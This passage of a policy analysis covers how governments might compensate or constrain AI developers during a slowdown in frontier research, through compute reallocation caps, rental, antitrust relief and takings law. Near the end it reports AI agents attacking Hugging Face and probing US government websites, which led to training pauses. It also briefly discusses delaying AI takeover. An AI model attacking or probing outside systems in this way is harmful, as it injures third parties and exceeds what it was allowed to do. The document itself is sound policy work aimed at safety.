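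Later filings give a larger total. By 10 November Anthropic had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. This total is hard to compare with the smaller one because much of it runs until 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half falls due by 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the filing put the total at $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or rights to terminate.

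Some suppliers would be much easier to leave than others. The table lists five of the contracts from the prospectus that are reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
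| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract or fails to deliver |

A research halt would leave most of these bills in place, but Anthropic would still have the chips and could use them for something else. Under the incremental-cost principle, compensation should therefore cover only the difference between what the chips would have earned in research and what they can earn elsewhere. The contracts may also be more flexible than they look. Mint quotes a cloud-spending specialist who thinks Anthropic and Amazon will almost certainly renegotiate their ten-year agreement long before it ends. During a slowdown, a government might achieve more by helping developers and suppliers spread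 deliveries over a longer period than by paying for capacity nobody needs yet.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre. They estimate that opening an American site one year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. A three-month delay costs about $178 million. The owner sells computing time later than planned, some of its capital earns nothing in the meantime, and a developer that uses its own site falls behind in research.

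Idling a running site costs much more. A new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year. Switching it off saves electricity, which costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the model, so the table deducts 5 percent. It scales both costs in proportion to size.

| Size of site or group of sites | Opening one year late | Idling for one year |
|---|---|---|
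| 100 megawatts | $0.55 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 1 gigawatt | $5.5 billion | $23 billion |
| 10 gigawatts | $55 billion | $228 billion |

The difference arises because a delayed site can still earn most of its revenue later. The chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so an owner who knows about the delay early enough may be able to order them later or buy better ones. A running site's chips are already installed and losing value. Owners replace them every three to six years, so an idle year can use up a sixth to a third of their useful life.

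The larger figures are less reliable. The model describes a site too small for frontier training, and its results depend on rental prices at the time. If a government took ten gigawatts off the market, the price of the remaining capacity would probably rise. The owners of idle sites would then claim larger losses, while their competitors profited from the shortage.

For a whole company, the cost depends on which work stops. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 and brought in $16.3 billion of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models if it stopped only its research on better ones. If it stopped everything for a year, it would lose about $81 billion of revenue at the October rate and still owe suppliers most of what was due.

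An AI developer's main loss from a research halt would be its position against competitors, and that loss would be much smaller if they all stopped together. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American developers would lose revenue in a slowdown, but that this revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese developers. A government would therefore owe a company more for halting it alone than for halting the whole industry.

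### Renting chips and buying safety research

The simplest way to pay would be to rent the chips and leave them idle or use them for something harmless. In April 2026, an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08, up 48 percent in two months, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. A Texas site that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe had about 100,000 such chips and just over 200 megawatts of capacity, so one gigawatt could power roughly 500,000. Renting them for a year would cost about $18 billion at the April price. That is close to the revenue figure above, which suggests the idling costs in the table are at least the right order of magnitude.

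Renting has the same weakness that ran through the Nunn–Lugar programme: the seller can spend the money on whatever it likes. An AI company could rent out its old chips and use the money to order new ones. To prevent this, a government would also have to limit the company's total capacity, and it might then not need to rent anything.

A government could instead sign purchase contracts for safety research, paying a developer for each completed study or each hour of computing time. That would move the same staff and machines from dangerous work to useful work. But it is hard to know how much of the research the developer would have done anyway. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the computing capacity it had secured by then on one kind of safety research, and a government that paid for the same work would have bought nothing new. Some safety research also makes models more capable.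 *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes making developers publish nearly all the code and results from their safety allocation, rather than trying to separate safety research from capability research. Competitors could then copy any advance, so a developer would have little reason to hide capability research there.

### Liability and antitrust relief

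The government could compensate developers that keep to an approved pace by shielding them from some lawsuits. This would cost the treasury nothing at first, but it would limit other people's right to sue. That is reasonable for claims by investors or suppliers over late products. Blocking claims by people whom a model has harmed would leave the victims to bear their own losses and give developers less reason to be careful.

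Antitrust relief removes a legal risk for developers that agree to slow their work. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop products more slowly is clearly open to challenge. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that price competition between engineers would endanger the public.

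Congress could permit AI developers to agree on research limits while keeping the ban on agreements about prices, wages or customers. This would have no value to a developer that wanted to keep going, but it could be very valuable to one that wanted to slow down and feared being the only one, because the benefit of stopping depends heavily on what competitors do.

An alternative to paying companies to use less computing is to tax the computing they use. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the computing capacity that companies use for research, with a tax below the cap that rises as they use more. A tax of $4 on each hour of research computing gives a company the same reason to cut back as a payment of $4 for each hour it gives up. But the company pays the tax, which makes owning chips less attractive, whereas receiving a payment would make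 it more attractive.

### Moving compute from research to customers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November 2026 plan, proposes that developers limit the share of their compute that goes into making AI more capable and use the rest for other things, mostly serving customers. The plan needs no public money. IFP, an American think tank, has suggested a similar emergency measure that would create incentives to move resources towards wider use of AI if automated research crossed a danger threshold.

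Each company would log every job on its chips and then classify it, counting work that improved both safety and capabilities as capability research. An independent auditor would check the totals. A longer web version, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), suggests that companies might publish the results every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they had not classed as capability research.

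The proposal illustrates the change with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer work that the company later uses for training. This example is looser than the limit used in the plan's main estimate. Larsen and Dean think a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or the MIRI treaty.

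In the terms used for the earlier cases, this is paid substitution, with customers supplying part of the money. The company in the example could sell almost 2.7 times as much computing time as before. The extra supply would lower prices, but revenue would still rise as long as prices fell by less than 63 percent. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, so at least some of the extra capacity should sell. In the first half of 2026, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of its chips are paid for or under contract whether or not it sells the time.

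A company that turns customers away to do research must expect the research to be worth more than the sales, and under a cap on research it would lose the difference. But part of that research's value comes from staying ahead of competitors doing the same, and a cap on every developer would remove much of that value. The participation constraint is therefore much easier to satisfy for the whole industry than for any company acting alone.

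A slowdown would have mixed effects on suppliers. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the investment firm Invesco says demand for compute comes from building better models and from wider use, and expects a slowdown to threaten demand from building better models. Reallocation would support demand from wider use. Invesco expects any harm to the investment boom to be brief, partly because it doubts that developers are serious about slowing down.

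The August version of the plan by Lifland and colleagues was much tighter. Its example minimum shares, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety work, would have left at most 5 percent for everything else. Both versions set percentages, which restrict a company less as it grows. If a company cut capability research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute, and its compute doubled every six months, it would be using as many chips for that research as before after about 12 and a half months. Higher sales would help to pay for that growth.

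### Should customers give up compute for safety?

Larsen and Dean assume that the compute should come from capability research. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tests the alternative of taking it from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a developer that wants to do more safety research and can take the compute from either source. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. At this speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best experts.

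The speed of progress at any moment is

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where F is the capability reached so far, x is the share of compute in capability research, K is the company's total compute and φ(F) measures how much the current model speeds up research. Gan sets ε at one half. Halving the research share therefore cuts the speed to about 71 percent, so researchers lose less time than they lose chips.

The formula also gives a rough check on Larsen and Dean's estimate. If a company takes 18 months with 64 percent of its compute in capability research, cutting that share to 15 percent reduces its speed to √(15/64), or 48 percent, of what it would otherwise have been. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every twelve. The company would then need about 27 months, a delay of nine months. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is somewhat longer, but the two are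 fairly close, and Gan's figures are assumptions too.

If a company takes compute from customers, they lose services immediately and capability progress continues at full speed. Taking it from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. Slower progress also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous and makes customers wait longer for better ones. Customers also wait longer for more computing time, because the company needs chips for capability research until it reaches the end point.

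Gan compares taking compute for safety work from customers with taking it from capability research, based on how much each reduces the risk for a given loss of services. The comparison depends on how many research chips could serve customers after research ends. In the main scenario, taking compute from customers reduces the risk more for the same loss if customers would get more than 63.5 percent of the compute once research ends. Their share would be 95 percent if all the research chips switched to serving them, so the compute for safety work should come from customers. If none could switch, customers' share would stay at 45 percent, and capability research should contribute compute.

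The result also depends on how much research the company already does. Above a research share of 64 percent, capability research becomes the cheaper source even if every chip can switch. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, which would put it above that threshold. But this spending includes safety research and internal use, so Anthropic's capability share must be lower, and may well be close to 64 percent.

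In the main scenario, customers give up services equal to about 2.1 months of normal use, and the safety work comes early. This cuts the assumed risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Gan says these results follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also has only one developer and represents its rivals as a deadline. It is most useful for showing that customers can contribute to a slowdown by giving up computing time now or by waiting longer for better models. Larsen and Dean's plan gives them more computing time immediately but makes them wait for the better models.

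### When a halt order would require compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. This requirement clearly applies if officials seize a data centre and run it themselves, but applies much less often if they leave the owner in possession and forbid one use of the property.

During the Second World War, the US government ordered the closure of gold mines it considered inessential so that miners and equipment could be used to mine more useful metals. The mine owners sued, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court decided that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. Wartime gave the government unusual latitude, but a temporary ban on training AI models would be a similar kind of order.

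For most restrictions, courts weigh the factors set out in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner invested, and what kind of action the government took. Several features of a training ban would favour the government:

- The chips could still serve customers, so they would keep much of their value.
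- A pause might be temporary. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment.
- Owners of business equipment have weaker protection than landowners. The Court said in 1992 that they should expect new rules might make such property worthless.

Developers would have a better case if the government went further. A rule that made them hand over chips would probably require payment, since the Court in 2015 required it for raisins that farmers had to surrender. Publishing secret research could also be a taking if the government had promised to keep it confidential, as the Court held for pesticide data in 1984, which could matter for plans that make companies publish their work. Letting inspectors in is a smaller difficulty, because although the Court has treated a right of outsiders to enter private land as a taking, it made an exception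 for ordinary safety inspections.

Suppliers would have an even weaker claim. In 1923 the Court denied compensation to a company that had lost a valuable steel contract because the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A bank that had lent against a data centre would usually have to seek repayment from the borrower or its guarantors rather than the government.

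These rules help to explain the design of the MIRI draft treaty. Its Article V brings large groups of chips under monitoring but leaves the data centres in private hands. Inspectors need to know where the chips are and how their owners use them, which does not require the government to buy them. Private operators can keep running existing models for customers and paying for the buildings and electricity. If the government took ownership, it would be acquiring the sites rather than restricting their use, and it would owe their full market value. Germany's constitutional court relied on much the same distinction when it found that the nuclear exit was not an expropriation.

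U.S. law might therefore require little or no compensation for a training ban, although litigation could take years and no court has ruled on such a ban. The government might still pay to avoid the lawsuits, as Germany did with coal.

### Payment for racing, and who qualifies

A company that expects compensation has less reason to limit its investment. If the government will rent any chips it orders out of use, the company risks little by buying too many. A payment that grows with the recipient's activity encourages more of that activity, as happened with payments for destroying the waste gas HFC-23.

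A cut-off date helps, but the choice of date matters a great deal when companies are growing so fast. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware. A fund that counted commitments up to the later date would recognise almost five times as much as one that stopped at the earlier date. An early date is also fairer to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September 2026, and a company that signs contracts after its industry has begun to discuss a slowdown can hardly claim that one was unforeseen.

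Chip-rental firms, smaller laboratories and companies that had only planned to train a large model could also claim that the halt had cost them money. The Multilateral Fund could check whether a factory existed and what it made, but an AI fund would have to judge whether a laboratory with a few thousand chips and an ambitious business plan would ever have competed at the frontier. The safest rule would be to pay only for equipment that was running before the cut-off date, although some honest claimants would then receive nothing.

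That rule would favour companies that were already large, and so would a cap on research. An established developer can shift chips from research to serving its millions of existing customers. A new company with no product may use 90 percent of its chips for research, and under a 15 percent cap it would immediately have to find buyers for most of them. If it owned 10,000 chips and its largest competitor owned a million, it could use 1,500 for capability research while the competitor used 150,000. It could no longer catch up the way new companies usually do, by devoting a larger share of its resources to research. Smaller firms could reasonably complain that the cap preserved the leaders' advantage.

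Exempting small companies would answer part of the complaint, and Dean and Larsen include a way to limit their plan to frontier developers. But a company near the cutoff for an exemption would have a reason to split in two or stay just below it. Antitrust relief also favors large developers. If only the largest may agree on a pace, they can choose one that suits them, so the government would at least have to sit in on the negotiations and let newcomers join.

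Penalties can also keep companies out of a voluntary agreement. In an invented example, joining is worth 10 more than staying out to a company that keeps the rules, and cheating would gain it another 20. Inspectors catch half of the cheats and wrongly accuse one honest company in ten. Cheating therefore raises the chance of a fine by 40 percentage points, so a fine above 50 deters it. But wrongful accusations cost honest companies a tenth of the fine on average, so they will stay out if the fine is above 100.

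A fine between 50 and 100 works. But if inspectors wrongly accuse one honest company in five, the fine has to exceed about 67 to deter cheating, and honest companies stay out at anything above 50, so no fine can deter cheating without also keeping honest companies out. At a fine of 67, paying about 4.3 to each member that inspectors had not accused of cheating would bring honest companies back. More accurate inspections would solve the same problem without the payment and would probably be a better use of the money.

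### Pauses without payment

In 2026 several developers stopped or delayed work, although nobody is known to have paid them for it. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

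OpenAI went further that month, pausing training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. The company promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of problems in internal tests.

If the companies had continued, another attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws or the loss of large customers, so a short pause may have been in their commercial interest. They could also have kept selling their existing models. If OpenAI had left a full gigawatt of computing capacity idle for two weeks, it would have given up about $0.9 billion in possible revenue at the Carnegie study's prices, but it could presumably have used many of the chips for other work.

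Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some freedom to accept losses of this kind. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters. Outside investors would therefore find it hard to stop a voluntary pause, though they could sell their shares. The company would still have to pay its suppliers.

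The pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, and each followed a specific failure or worry inside the company. A year-long cap would apply even to developers that had done nothing wrong, and would stay in place while competitors abroad caught up. Companies that stopped for two weeks at their own expense might still refuse a year-long cap unless they were compensated or required by law to accept it.
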